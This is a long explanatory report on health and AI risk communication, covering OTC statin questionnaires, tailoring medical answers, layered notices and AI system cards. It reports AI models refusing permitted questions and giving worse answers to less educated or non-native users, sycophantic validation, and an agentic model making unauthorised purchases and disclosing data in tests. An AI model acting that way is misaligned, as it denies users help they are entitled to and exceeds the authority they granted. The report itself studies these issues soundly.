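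About 72% of the 662 people who saw one version of an over-the-counter label for lovastatin correctly judged whether the drug was right for them, according to The Hospitalist's *FDA Panel Rejects OTC Switch for Lovastatin*. Of the 662, 439 correctly decided against the drug, 34 correctly decided that it suited them, and 189 got it wrong. FDA's advisers worried that people at low risk would take a drug they didn't need and that people at high risk would treat themselves instead of seeing a doctor. They voted 10 to 2 against approval.

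Pfizer's trial of over-the-counter Lipitor in about 1,311 people failed because the company could not show that they checked their cholesterol as directed and then acted properly on the result, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Pfizer ends OTC Lipitor program after trial fails*.

### Asking questions before selling a statin

Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at Cleveland Clinic, and his colleagues replaced the buyer's judgement with a questionnaire. In *Technology-Assisted Self-Selection of Candidates for Nonprescription Statin Therapy* (2021), they asked 500 people, 83 of them with limited literacy, to complete a web program at home that assessed whether low-dose rosuvastatin, a statin, was suitable for them.

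The program's result matched a clinician's in 96.2% of cases, according to Healio's *Web app for self-prescription of statins 96% concordant with physician reviewers* (2021). That is far better than the 72% from Merck's label, but the breakdown is less impressive. The counts below come from Healio's reported percentages and errors.

| Program's result compared with the clinician's | People |
|---|---|
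| Both said the drug was suitable | 23 |
| Both said it was unsuitable | 458 |
| Program wrongly approved the person | 3 |
| Program wrongly rejected the person | 14 |
| Program wrongly told the person to ask a doctor | 2 |

The researchers let anyone take part, so over nine in ten participants were unsuitable for the statin. Nissen told Healio that the FDA wanted accuracy of at least 90%. A program that rejected everybody could have met that standard, because it would have matched the clinicians about 92% of the time. The program being tested wrongly approved only 3 people, but it also rejected 14 of the roughly 37 people for whom the statin was apparently suitable.

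The larger TACTiC trial focused on people who were likely to be suitable. Participants answered advertisements for a study about heart health, then entered their cholesterol, blood pressure, medical history and other medicines, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Web App Enables Safe, Effective Nonprescription Statin Use*. The program applied the 2018 American guidelines on cholesterol treatment and gave one of three results: "OK to use", "Ask a doctor" or "Do not use".

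Of the 12,624 people who completed the questionnaire, 10,332 were told not to use the drug. The researchers invited the others to a video appointment with a clinician, who did not know their answers and made a separate judgement using verified test results. The 1,196 people who joined the study could then buy the statin for home delivery for six months. They had to complete a shorter questionnaire before each new order.

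The program's first result matched the clinician's for 90.7% of participants (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 92.3%), and the final results, at the end of treatment, matched for 98.1%. About 84% of participants had their cholesterol measured again, the step on which Pfizer's attempt had failed. Their "bad" cholesterol fell by an average of 35.5%. None of the 27 serious adverse events was related to the drug.

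A high match is more informative here than in the 2021 study, because a program could not have achieved it by rejecting everyone. But the clinicians never saw the 10,332 people the program rejected, so TACTiC can't show how many of them should have had a statin, though the earlier study suggests that some should have.

Neither study randomly assigned people to a label or a questionnaire. Merck tested a different drug, with different rules about who should take it, so the gap between 72% and 91% or 96% is only a rough guide to how much the questions helped. Only about 4% of TACTiC participants read at or below an eighth-grade level. AstraZeneca, which sells rosuvastatin as Crestor, paid for the trial.

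Even so, a program that asks questions has an advantage over a printed list, because the reader supplies facts such as age, cholesterol and current medicines, and the program applies the rules. Nissen said earlier attempts had "relied too much on reading drug labels, which consumers don't tend to do well".

### FDA's extra step

Until recently, FDA could approve a nonprescription drug only if its label gave people enough information to choose and use it safely. FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (December 2024) lets a company propose an extra step that buyers must complete, such as a questionnaire, when the label alone isn't enough. The company must carry out the step as approved and report failures to FDA.

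The package must carry a prominent notice about the questionnaire. FDA's *7 Things to Know About the Nonprescription Drug Product* also tells people not to take such a drug just because a relative bought it. The questionnaire checks whether the drug suits the buyer, but anyone in the house can open the box once it is at home.

A company may not replace label warnings with a questionnaire. Hayes (2025), in *Convergence*, reports that the FDA wants companies to write a complete label first, test whether people understand it, and propose an extra step only if the label is not enough. Theresa Michele, who directs the FDA's nonprescription drugs office, complained of companies "cherry-picking the warnings and precautions you like and ignoring the rest".

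The rule took effect on 27 May 2025, four months late, after the Trump administration froze new regulations. FDA has not yet approved any drug under it. A consultant told Hayes that AstraZeneca would probably be the first company to apply, with rosuvastatin. For now, the evidence that questions can replace a doctor's judgement comes from trials in which people knew researchers were watching, whereas a shopper at home who is refused a statin might go back and enter a different cholesterol level.

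### What an assistant can tell about its user

An assistant sometimes asks questions too, but it can form an impression of the user without asking, from what they say about themselves, how they write, or memory stored from earlier conversations. Someone who writes "QT prolongation" instead of "a heart rhythm problem", or who mentioned a pharmacology exam last month, probably has some medical knowledge.

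Any of these clues can mislead. A patient who has lived with a rare disease for 20 years may use its vocabulary like a specialist but know little about other illnesses. A tired nurse may type badly on a phone. Stored memory can be out of date or describe a daughter who shares her father's account. The user usually can't see what the assistant has assumed, whereas someone who enters the wrong age in a questionnaire can see and correct it.

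Models can adapt to a user's expertise when a conversation gives clear clues about it. In OpenAI's *HealthBench*, Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested models on 5,000 realistic health conversations, using marking criteria written by 262 doctors. Some conversations tested whether a model recognised the user as a professional or a layperson and adjusted its vocabulary and level of detail. Models did better on these than on conversations that lacked an important fact, which a model often had to ask for to respond well. The benchmark marks the answers, so it doesn't show whether a layperson would have understood them.

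An assistant that doesn't ask questions can miss important details. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical situations. Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who discussed the same situations with the models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. One reason was that people often didn't give the models important details. The statin program avoids this problem because users can't finish the questionnaire without entering their other medicines.

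### Worse answers for some users

Simpler words may help a reader with little education, but giving them less accurate information, or less of it, does not. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether language models give some users worse information. They put science questions and questions about common misconceptions to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. Before each question, they added a short invented biography of the user, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin.

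The models tended to answer less accurately when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English, and the effects were largest for people with both. Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer about 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Some refusals were condescending. The model also withheld answers on subjects such as anatomy and nuclear power from some less educated foreign users, although it answered the same questions correctly for others.

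This comparison is unusually clear because the questions stayed the same. A user who receives a wrong answer or a refusal cannot know that someone with a degree would have received a correct answer. However, few real users begin with a biography, and answering a multiple-choice question is quite different from having a conversation about medicines.

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) later tested subtler clues by adding typing errors, extra spaces, or uncertain or colourful language to patients' messages while keeping the medical facts the same. Four models, including GPT-4, became more likely to advise patients to manage the problem at home, with increases of roughly 7% to 9%. Nobody told the models about the patients' education. A person who writes hesitantly may have good reason to worry, so advice to stay at home could be dangerous.

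OpenAI found much smaller differences when it varied only the user's name. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) reported no difference in the overall quality of ChatGPT's answers to people whose names suggested different genders or ethnic groups, and found that harmful stereotypes were rare. A name is weak evidence of what someone knows, so this result doesn't contradict the others. It suggests that personal information in an assistant's memory doesn't necessarily make its answers worse.

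All these experiments used models that companies have since replaced. The results show that unequal answers can happen, but not how often they happen with the assistants people use in late 2026. Developers could find out cheaply by repeating the tests on each new model.

### A nurse and a parent ask about ibuprofen

Suppose a hospital nurse and a 16-year-old girl's worried father each ask an assistant whether the girl, who takes lithium, can have ibuprofen for a sprained ankle. Lithium treats bipolar disorder, and an effective dose is not far below a poisonous one. Ibuprofen can make the kidneys remove lithium more slowly, which raises its level in the blood.

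The table shows how an assistant might tailor its answer.

| Part of the answer | For the nurse | For the father |
|---|---|---|
| What to do | Don't give ibuprofen unless her lithium prescriber has agreed. | Don't give her ibuprofen unless the doctor who prescribes her lithium has agreed. |
| The serious risk | It can raise lithium to a poisonous level. | It can make lithium build up to a poisonous level. |
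| When to get help | Vomiting, bad shaking, unsteadiness or confusion needs urgent assessment and a lithium level. | Get emergency help if she is vomiting, shaking badly, unsteady on her feet or confused. |
| Extra detail | NSAIDs reduce renal lithium clearance. If the prescriber decides to use one, agree when to recheck the level and renal function. | If she has already taken some, ring her doctor or a pharmacist now, even if she seems well. Ask them which painkiller she can have. |

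The last row differs most. The nurse can use the mechanism and the reminder about blood tests, neither of which would help the father decide what to do this evening. He is more likely to need to know what to do if his daughter has already taken a tablet. The assistant could also change the order, for example putting the emergency signs first if he mentions that she has been sick.

Every user should get the first three rows, which give the action, the serious harm and the signs that call for urgent help. "Ask a pharmacist about interactions" would be simpler than the father's version, but it leaves out the danger. The nurse's version would be shorter if it assumed she already knew the danger, but she might not know it if her ward rarely uses lithium.

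The core also uses plain words for both readers. A plain sentence delays an expert by perhaps a second. Telling the nurse to look for "ataxia" instead of "unsteadiness" would have saved no space, and it would have made the warning useless to any layperson who received her version by mistake.

The tailored answers still depend on facts that neither person has given. If the girl has kidney disease or has been vomiting all day, the danger is greater no matter who is asking. Those facts should change the warning itself, while the reader's expertise should mainly change how the assistant explains it. The statin program uses only medical facts, such as the buyer's cholesterol and other medicines, so it doesn't need to guess the buyer's education.

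### How often a good guess goes wrong

An assistant that guesses fairly accurately whether a reader is a health professional can still send the expert version to many laypeople. If 100 people ask about lithium and ibuprofen, 10 of them health professionals, and the assistant correctly identifies 90% of each group, it will send the expert version to 9 professionals and 9 laypeople.

| | Gets the expert version | Gets the lay version |
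|---|---|---|
| 10 professionals | 9 | 1 |
| 90 laypeople | 9 | 81 |

Half of the 18 people who get the expert version are laypeople. If that version omits the instruction not to give ibuprofen, those nine people miss it. If it includes all the core information in plain words and adds some technical detail, they only encounter a few confusing sentences.

The opposite mistake matters less in this example, because the one professional who gets the lay version may be irritated and ask for more. But a lay version that left out a rare risk to avoid alarming people would be more harmful, because 81 laypeople would not know to ask about it. A leaflet can also omit a rare risk, but a doctor can read the same leaflet and notice the omission, whereas nobody sees all the versions of an assistant's answer.

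Explicit claims of expertise seem safer to act on than guesses based on a person's spelling, but an assistant usually can't check them. Someone who types "I'm a nurse" may be a nurse, a student, a frightened relative hoping for a franker answer, or a person trying to obtain dangerous information. For most questions about side effects and interactions, this hardly matters, because the technical prescribing information is public and a relative who wants the detail should be able to get it.

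Whether the claim is true matters more when the assistant would use it as a reason to leave something out or to give information that could help someone hurt themselves. The claim is easy to make, so it is poor evidence for doing either. The statin program also relies on what people type, but its rules turn them away or send them to a doctor when their answers suggest danger, and TACTiC compared its results with verified blood tests. An assistant that removes a warning whenever someone mentions being a nurse has no such checks.

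### One text for everyone

Given these problems, a developer might prefer to send everyone the same warning. A single text is fair in the sense that a cleaner and a surgeon are both told about every risk. Regulators, doctors and journalists can read and criticize it, and researchers can test it on weak readers before anyone depends on it. The FDA can approve the wording of a Medication Guide partly because there is only one version to review.

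The same words affect readers differently. The redesigned guides left a wide gap between readers with high and low literacy, and the effect of Zhou and colleagues' risk cards depended on what people already knew about AI. A single text also has to include warnings for every illness and combination of drugs, so most readers must search through risks that don't apply to them. Merck tried to help people with this by using a label and a decision tree, but more than a quarter still chose wrongly.

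Whether an assistant should guess or ask depends on what it doesn't know about the user. It can reasonably guess how technical its vocabulary should be, because the user can ask for a simpler or fuller version. It should ask about a fact that would change the advice, such as kidney disease. If the situation is too urgent to wait for an answer, it can give the most important warning first and ask afterwards. For example, it should first tell a father not to give his daughter ibuprofen, and then ask about her kidneys.

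Asking users questions also has drawbacks. TACTiC participants had volunteered for a study about heart health, so they were probably more patient than someone with a quick question. People may stop answering if an assistant asks six questions before every reply, or may resent having to disclose an illness. A developer can limit this by having the assistant ask only when the answer would change its advice. The user's level of education would rarely change it.

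Users could also correct a wrong guess more easily if the assistant stated it. The assistant could say in one line, "I've assumed you're not a health professional", and offer a button for the technical version. If it used stored memory, it could add, "I've assumed this is for you, and that you still take lithium", which would alert a user who was asking for somebody else. The assistant should state an assumption only when it affects the answer, or people will soon ignore such lines.

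Nobody appears to have run a trial comparing these approaches with real readers. A trial could randomly assign people with low and high health literacy to read a single standard text, an answer tailored to a guess about the reader, or an answer tailored after asking the reader questions, and then ask them what the father should do with the ibuprofen. Developers can test the core warnings without recruiting patients, by sending the same question with hundreds of different biographies and writing styles and counting how many answers omit the danger of lithium poisoning or the instruction not to give ibuprofen. If users who write badly get answers without the warning more often, the developer should fix that before offering any further tailoring.

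## A short summary in front of a long document

A developer that doesn't know who is reading can give everyone the same short summary and link to the details. This works only if the summary is enough for most decisions, and if the people who need more can find the longer text and will open it. US television advertisements for medicines depend on the same two conditions, because viewers have to look up most of a drug's risks themselves. One of the few direct tests comes from website privacy policies, which companies began to layer about twenty years ago.

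### Privacy notices in two layers

McDonald and Cranor (2008) estimated that the privacy policies of the 75 most popular websites took an average of ten minutes each to read, at 250 words a minute. The law firm Hunton & Williams had popularised a shorter alternative, a one-screen notice with standard headings and a link to the full policy. Microsoft, IBM and other large companies had adopted it by 2005, and European regulators supported it.

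McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, tested layered privacy policies on 749 internet users in late 2008. Each person answered questions while looking at one real company's policy, with the company's name changed to "Acme". Some saw the full policy in ordinary prose, some saw a layered version, and others saw a report from Privacy Finder, a tool that turns a machine-readable policy into a bulleted list with standard wording.

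The researchers had layered policies for only three of their six companies, including one they wrote themselves for O'Reilly. The table gives the percentage of people who answered each of two questions correctly for those three companies. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "does not say", so guessing would score about 33%.

| Question and company | Full prose | Layered | Privacy Finder |
|---|---|---|---|
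| Does the site use cookies? Microsoft | 96 | 86 | 98 |
| IBM | 86 | 69 | 91 |
| O'Reilly | 100 | 80 | 94 |
| Can it use your number for telemarketing? Microsoft | 41 | 16 | 67 |
| IBM | 42 | 33 | 82 |
| O'Reilly | 26 | 34 | 55 |

The cookie question was easy because people could scan a full policy for the word "cookie". Readers of the layered versions still did worse on it for all three companies. IBM's short notice mentioned only that people could turn cookies off, so readers had to infer that the site used them or open the full policy.

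The telemarketing results are less clear than they look from the overall averages. Across all the companies, 28% of people answered correctly with a layered policy, 39% with prose and 61% with Privacy Finder. But the prose figure includes three companies that had no layered version. For the three companies in the table, which did have one, prose readers averaged about 35%, so the layered and prose scores differed by about 7 points instead of 11. When the researchers also accepted "does not say" as correct, the differences between formats were no longer statistically significant. People who gave that answer may have described the short notice accurately without opening the full policy.

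Another question was whether the policy linked to a form for leaving the company's email marketing list. O'Reilly's short notice described the link, and 92% of its readers answered correctly. Microsoft's short notice also had such a link, but identified it only as a "Web form", and 18% of its readers answered correctly. That is well below chance, so many readers apparently took the missing description to mean there was no such link.

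McDonald and colleagues did not record how many people clicked through to the second layer, but they inferred from the wrong answers that few did. In earlier tests, they had found that people rarely expanded the details in Privacy Finder, which normally shows the main points first. For this study they displayed the whole report at once, which may partly explain why it did so well.

People with layered policies were faster, taking 5.7 minutes on the telemarketing question compared with 8.2 for prose. They were less accurate, but they rated their policy easier to understand, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 4.4 for each of the other formats. The researchers concluded that a layered notice "effectively hides information" unless its first page covers every topic users care about.

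### Who opens the second layer

Evidence from AI products is newer but mostly indirect. In the experiments on hedges, people seldom searched the web after reading Copilot's unhedged answers, and showing people a diagram of the AI's uncertainty led them to check fewer links. These results are about checking answers rather than reading about the product's limits, but people who don't check answers seem unlikely to read about limits either.

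Professionals may not look for more information either. In *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study, participants wanted information about an AI tool to be available whenever they used it, preferably inside the software, and thought clinicians might otherwise ignore it. These are stated needs, so the interviews can't show whether clinicians would open a panel that was one click away.

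Suppose 100 people each have a question about a product's risks, and the summary answers it for 80 of them. Of the other 20, only 5 open the full document and 3 of those find the answer, so 83 people learn what they need. If twice as many people opened the document, 3 more would find their answer. Answering 4 more people's questions in the summary would do slightly more good. A developer should therefore put most of its effort into choosing what the summary covers.

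The 17 people who miss out may have the most at stake, like the patient who takes both doxycycline and isotretinoin. The link's wording matters most for them. "Do you take other medicines?" gives that patient a reason to open it that "More information" doesn't.

A developer can test both conditions at once by asking some questions that the summary answers and some that only the longer text answers, then recording who opens the longer text and whether they find what they need. McDonald and colleagues asked questions but had no data on clicks. Many companies record clicks, but clicks alone don't show whether the people who stayed on the first page needed the longer text.

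### What stands behind the one-line notice

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is an example of the longest layer. OpenAI published it on 3 September and added to it during the month. It has about 248,000 characters, or very roughly 40,000 words, which would take more than two and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute.

The card's subjects include health questions, protections for teenagers, computer hacking and whether the model can hide its reasoning from OpenAI's monitors. *Deployment safety*, the page where OpenAI collects its system cards, describes them as "technical work", and the text is written for readers who know the field. OpenAI also publishes separate cards and addenda for related models, such as GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, so a user has to know which model produced an answer before choosing a document.

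OpenAI offers a summary, *Safety overview* (2026), which makes seven points about GPT-6 Astra in roughly 800 words and links to the full card. It takes three or four minutes to read, but ordinary users would struggle with phrases such as "checkpoint encryption" and "Pareto improvement". It is better suited to a journalist or a specialist in a hurry.

The summary also leaves out factual errors, which are the subject of the notice that users see. Its seven points cover hacking ability, attempts to bypass the safeguards, how well the model follows its instructions, monitoring, and dangerous requests. Mei and colleagues argue that disclosure should help people understand the behaviour they see when they use a system. For most people, that behaviour includes wrong answers but probably nothing to do with encryption.

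The full card doesn't give readers a usable figure for how often the model is wrong, either. Its section on hallucinations reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI tested this on conversations that users had already flagged as containing errors, and warns against treating the results as everyday error rates. The health section gives Astra a score of 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench, but that score is adjusted for answer length and isn't the percentage of answers that were right.

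The two layers also differ. The summary is the card's opening section published as a separate page, but the card's version has an extra sentence about the limits of the tests that measure how well the model keeps to its instructions, so someone who reads only the short page misses that caveat. OpenAI expanded its discussion of those limits on 9 September and may have updated one copy and not the other.

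Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in the same week. Its executive summary names specialist tests such as ExploitBench. The card is more than 200 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong. The commentary is meant for a wide audience but assumes some familiarity with system cards, and it advises confused readers to ask an AI model.

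That advice suggests another kind of second layer. A patient could ask the assistant what its developer's tests found about medical answers, instead of searching 200 pages. But Google warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, and other assistants may do the same. A developer that wanted people to use the assistant this way would need to check its answers against the card.

### Borrowing the drug label

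Several groups have tried to write something between a one-line notice and a technical report. An early attempt came from Duke University, where a team had built a model that estimated a patient's risk of dying in hospital at the time of admission. The team meant it to prompt early conversations about the goals of care, but somebody then asked whether it could also be used to decide who should go to intensive care.

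The question reminded them of an earlier model, which had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Those patients survived more often because hospitals had sent them to intensive care. A doctor who used that model to decide who needed less care could have harmed patients with asthma.

*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label for doctors and nurses. The label covers what the model does, how it calculates a risk, how well it performed, how to use it and when not to, with links to the published research. The example label, for a model that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), warns clinicians not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, not to use it in intensive care without further evaluation, and not to let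 it assign treatment automatically.

These warnings are specific because the model does one job in known hospitals. Sendak and colleagues also want each new hospital to have its own label, with figures for its own patients. They cite the drug facts box trials as a precedent, but they had not yet tested their own label and asked others to test it. Duke has since made Model Facts sheets for its machine learning projects, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*.

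Others have taken the comparison with medicines further by proposing labels for AI in health care. Gerke (2023), in *“Nutrition Facts Labels” for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices*, called for labelling standards for AI medical devices, including apps and wearables offered directly to consumers. In 2024, Elaine Nsoesie and Marzyeh Ghassemi proposed "responsible-use" labels for AI in health care, modelled on the labels FDA requires for prescription drugs. Ghassemi told MIT News' *3 Questions* that such labels could alert users to "potential side effects" and "adverse reactions". In a policy brief written with a Harvard group, the American Medical Informatics Association asked for labels in non-technical language and suggested that patients and health professionals may need different ones.

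*Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) proposes a label with two layers. The first is for everyone and aims for a sixth-grade reading level. The second gives clinicians details such as the model's design and the methods of any clinical studies. The team, from a committee of the American Psychiatric Association, criticises earlier labels for jargon and complicated statistics.

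But the first layer is long. The outline lists 40 items, only 7 of which are mainly for clinicians, leaving 33 for a patient to read. The item on whether the app is suitable in a crisis comes thirteenth, after the developer's details and insurance coverage, although someone who opens the label in a crisis needs it first. Moon and colleagues have not yet tested the label with users, and developers would be free to ignore it.

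### A one-page card against a full report

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) ran a user test in *Impact Assessment Card*. They began with three focus groups, in which 12 people sketched the card they would want. One participant suggested that a service like ChatGPT should show its card just before people finish registering. The final design fits a system's purpose, benefits, risks, safeguards, data and complaint contacts on one page, with a QR code linking to the full report.

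The researchers then recruited 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who roughly matched the population in age, sex and race. Each person used the card for one of two supermarket systems and a full report for the other. One system recognised shoppers' faces at the checkout and the other read number plates in the car park. Members of the public were asked to email whoever had installed the system, either thanking them or asking them to remove it, with reasons. Two of the researchers marked the emails out of 5 without knowing which document each writer had used.

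| | Full report | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Email quality, developers | 2.17 | 3.53 |
| Email quality, compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 |
| Email quality, public | 1.91 | 2.92 |
| Arguments per email, public | 1.57 | 2.34 |
| Time taken, public | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Preferred by the public | 30% | 70% |

Members of the public who had the card wrote better emails than developers who had the full report. The public's gain was about 0.9 standard deviations, much larger than most effects of redesigning medicine leaflets. The task was also closer to application than to comprehension, because people had to use the information to argue for a decision.

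The marking may have favoured the card, because emails scored highly if they gave varied arguments about risks, data, benefits and safeguards, which the card set out under clear headings. The card was also shorter than the report and laid out differently, so the test can't show which difference helped. The card's text suits readers aged 16 or 17 and would be too hard for many of the patients in the Shreveport sticker study.

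The test also did not show whether the two documents work as layers, because Bogucka and colleagues gave each person only one of them and did not measure whether anyone would scan the card's code to get to the report. Some people wanted more than the card contained, including a developer who suspected "there may be something missing in the big picture".

The researchers also cite an earlier experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues that used short and long cards to describe an AI model. Non-experts found the long cards harder to understand, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading the short ones. A company that mainly wants trust may therefore prefer the long cards, even though they are harder to understand.

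### One risk in three layers

The GPT-6 Astra card contains a limitation that matters to anyone who lets an assistant shop for them. OpenAI tested the model on tasks in realistic email, web and office programs, with ambiguous instructions and other traps, though every task could be completed safely. The default version of the model has instructions on when to stop and ask for approval, for instance before a purchase. In tests of that version, 3.0% of tasks had a bad outcome, and the rate for unauthorised transactions was 4.3%. The second rate is higher than the overall rate, so it presumably covers only the tasks that tested for such transactions.

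Here is how a developer might write that limitation in three layers.

| Layer | Possible text | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| One-line notice | This assistant may buy something without your approval. Check your orders when it finishes. | How often this happens and how to make it less likely |
| Short panel | The assistant should ask before it buys anything, but sometimes it doesn't. In tests designed to trip it up, it made a transaction without permission in about 4 of every 100 tasks that checked for this. The tests don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. Before you start, say what it may buy and the most it may spend. Afterwards, check your orders and your bank account. | Results for other models and other kinds of mistake, and how OpenAI ran the tests |
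| Pointer to the full text | "Buying without permission: test results", linked to the right section of the system card | Advice on what to do, and probably most readers |

The notice leaves out the 4.3% figure because it would mislead people without context. Readers might conclude that about one purchase in 23 goes wrong, but OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult. The panel has room to explain that difficulty.

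The panel leaves out some reassuring facts and some worrying ones. The rate of unauthorised transactions was 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the newer model is safer in this respect. But Astra also disclosed data it shouldn't have in 4.5% of the relevant tests, slightly more often than it made unauthorised transactions. Someone who uses the assistant for email rather than shopping should see that risk first. The developer could show each notice when a relevant task begins, so that someone asking about a rash sees neither.

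The pointer needs its own plain wording because the relevant section of the card is headed "Avoiding Misaligned Behavior in Realistic Work Environments". A shopper could scroll past that heading without realising that the section covers purchases, just as Microsoft's readers missed what "Web form" meant. The link should also open at that section, because the full document takes more than two hours to read.

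The developer could test these texts by asking people to give the assistant a shopping task, such as replacing a broken printer. The developer would count how many people set a spending limit, how many opened the panel and how many noticed an extra item in the order. If most people set no limit and never opened the panel, the developer should move the spending advice into the notice.

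## Which label findings carry over to assistants

Most of the evidence on how to write a short notice or panel comes from research on medicines. A developer who relies on it is arguing by analogy that plain wording should help people understand an AI notice because it helps them understand drug labels, which AI notices resemble.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, an argument by analogy starts from known similarities between two things and concludes that a further feature of the first plausibly belongs to the second too. Adding up similarities isn't enough, because some of them are irrelevant. For example, "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among lines, but the fact that swans of one colour often flock together is no reason to expect lines of equal length to occur in groups.

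A finding about medicine labels is more likely to hold for assistants if the same cause is present, so developers should ask why it held for labels and whether that reason applies to assistants.

Even a good analogy mainly shows what is worth testing. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S, which only morphine had done before. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people showed that it did. Most findings about medicine labels have not been tested on AI notices.

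Applying findings about medicine labels to AI assistants assumes that people process both kinds of warning in the same way and read them in similar settings, and that developers can state an assistant's risks in a form like a drug's.

### Understanding a warning and resisting an answer

People probably read warnings from assistants in much the same way as warnings on medicine labels. In slides on FDA's website, Pike-McCrudden lists the theories that guided the Drug Facts panel. They hold that people remember information better when it is grouped, take in more when they have less to hold in memory, and use mental shortcuts when their attention is divided. None of these theories is specific to medicines. Outside medicine, readers of layered privacy policies missed what the short version left out, and a one-page card helped people write better emails about supermarket cameras.

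People's behaviour after they understand a warning is less similar between medicine labels and AI assistants. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them. Their 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

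One group saw no warning. The other three saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The simplest banner said only that the chatbot was AI and not human. The second added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

Telling people only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two fuller banners lowered both trust in the chatbot and its perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But they did not clearly change how right people thought they had been, or whether people intended to apologise or make amends.

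The fuller banners may have helped a little. The confidence intervals include a drop of about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right, which is larger than the 0.15 the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest. Still, a developer who measured only trust would have overestimated how well the banners worked.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment in which about 1,500 people discussed policy issues with a chatbot. Telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive. Perhaps people can discount an argument when they know its purpose, but find it harder to discount praise for something they have already done. Nobody appears to have compared the two warnings in one experiment.

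Researchers who test drug labels don't face this problem. A tablet does not follow its warning with eight friendly messages.

### One error rate for every question

A drug facts box can list how many people became severely restless on Abilify and on placebo because researchers gave one drug to a defined group and counted the cases. An assistant's error rate depends much more on how people use it than a drug's side-effect rate does.

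*HalluWorld* (2026) reports how often tested models gave false answers about what had happened in a computer terminal. GPT-5.5 did so for 5.9% of questions overall, but the rate was 0.9% for questions about causes and 23.1% for questions that tested how it handled uncertainty. A notice that gave only the overall rate, as "about 6 in 100", would overstate the risk for people who asked only about causes and understate it for people who asked only the uncertain kind, and readers couldn't tell from the notice which applied to them.

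A model's error rate can depend even more on the subject than on the type of question. *GhostCite* (2026) tested whether the academic citations that models produced were valid. DeepSeek had the lowest overall rate of invalid citations, but its rate ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in another field.

Error rates also differ between models released at about the same time. In the *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests, GPT-5 answered 39% of difficult factual questions correctly. It answered 81% of the others wrongly instead of declining, or about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 because it declined much more often. Companies have since replaced both models. Unlike a drug, which stays the same from year to year, an assistant may switch to a different model within a month and keep its name.

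Zhou and colleagues argue that the usual techniques for communicating health risks assume that the possible actions and outcomes are limited and can be counted. People can ask a language model about anything, and nobody can reliably measure how often a prompt leads to harm. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend telling users where harm is likely to arise rather than how likely it is.

Leaving out numbers is good advice for a general notice, but developers can count errors on a narrow task, as OpenAI did when it tested how often its model made transactions without permission. Error rates are averages, but so are drug figures, which also hide differences between patients. A developer could test an assistant on thousands of ordinary photographs of medicine labels and report how often it misread the dose. The figure would apply only to that task and that version of the model.

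The error rate would still not measure harm, because users would notice some mistakes and others would be trivial. It would also lack the equivalent of a placebo column. To judge whether the assistant helps, a user would need to know how often people misread the dose without it.

### After a hundred good answers

Patients usually get a prescription drug from a pharmacist, who can explain the warning. People buy nonprescription drugs without such a "learned intermediary" (FDA, *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products*, 2010). Nonprescription drugs are the closer comparison for an assistant, because its users often read a notice with no one there to explain it.

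The FDA regulates what a nonprescription medicine label must contain, but no regulator approves an assistant's notice. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that disclosure is useful only if someone can audit and enforce it. By that standard, it finds even US food labels a poor model for AI.

The biggest difference between the settings is how often people use the product. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, asked people to choose between two buttons 100 times. One button always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents but carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15. Some participants learned of the possible loss before they began, and others after 50 choices.

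In the second half of one version, people who had received the warning late pressed the risky button 80% of the time, compared with 53% of those who had received it early. By then both groups had the same information and had seen the same payouts from both buttons, so the timing of the warning should have made no difference. Choosing the risky button was not a mistake, since it paid slightly more on average. The researchers found that people gave an early warning more weight and also tended to repeat their earlier choices.

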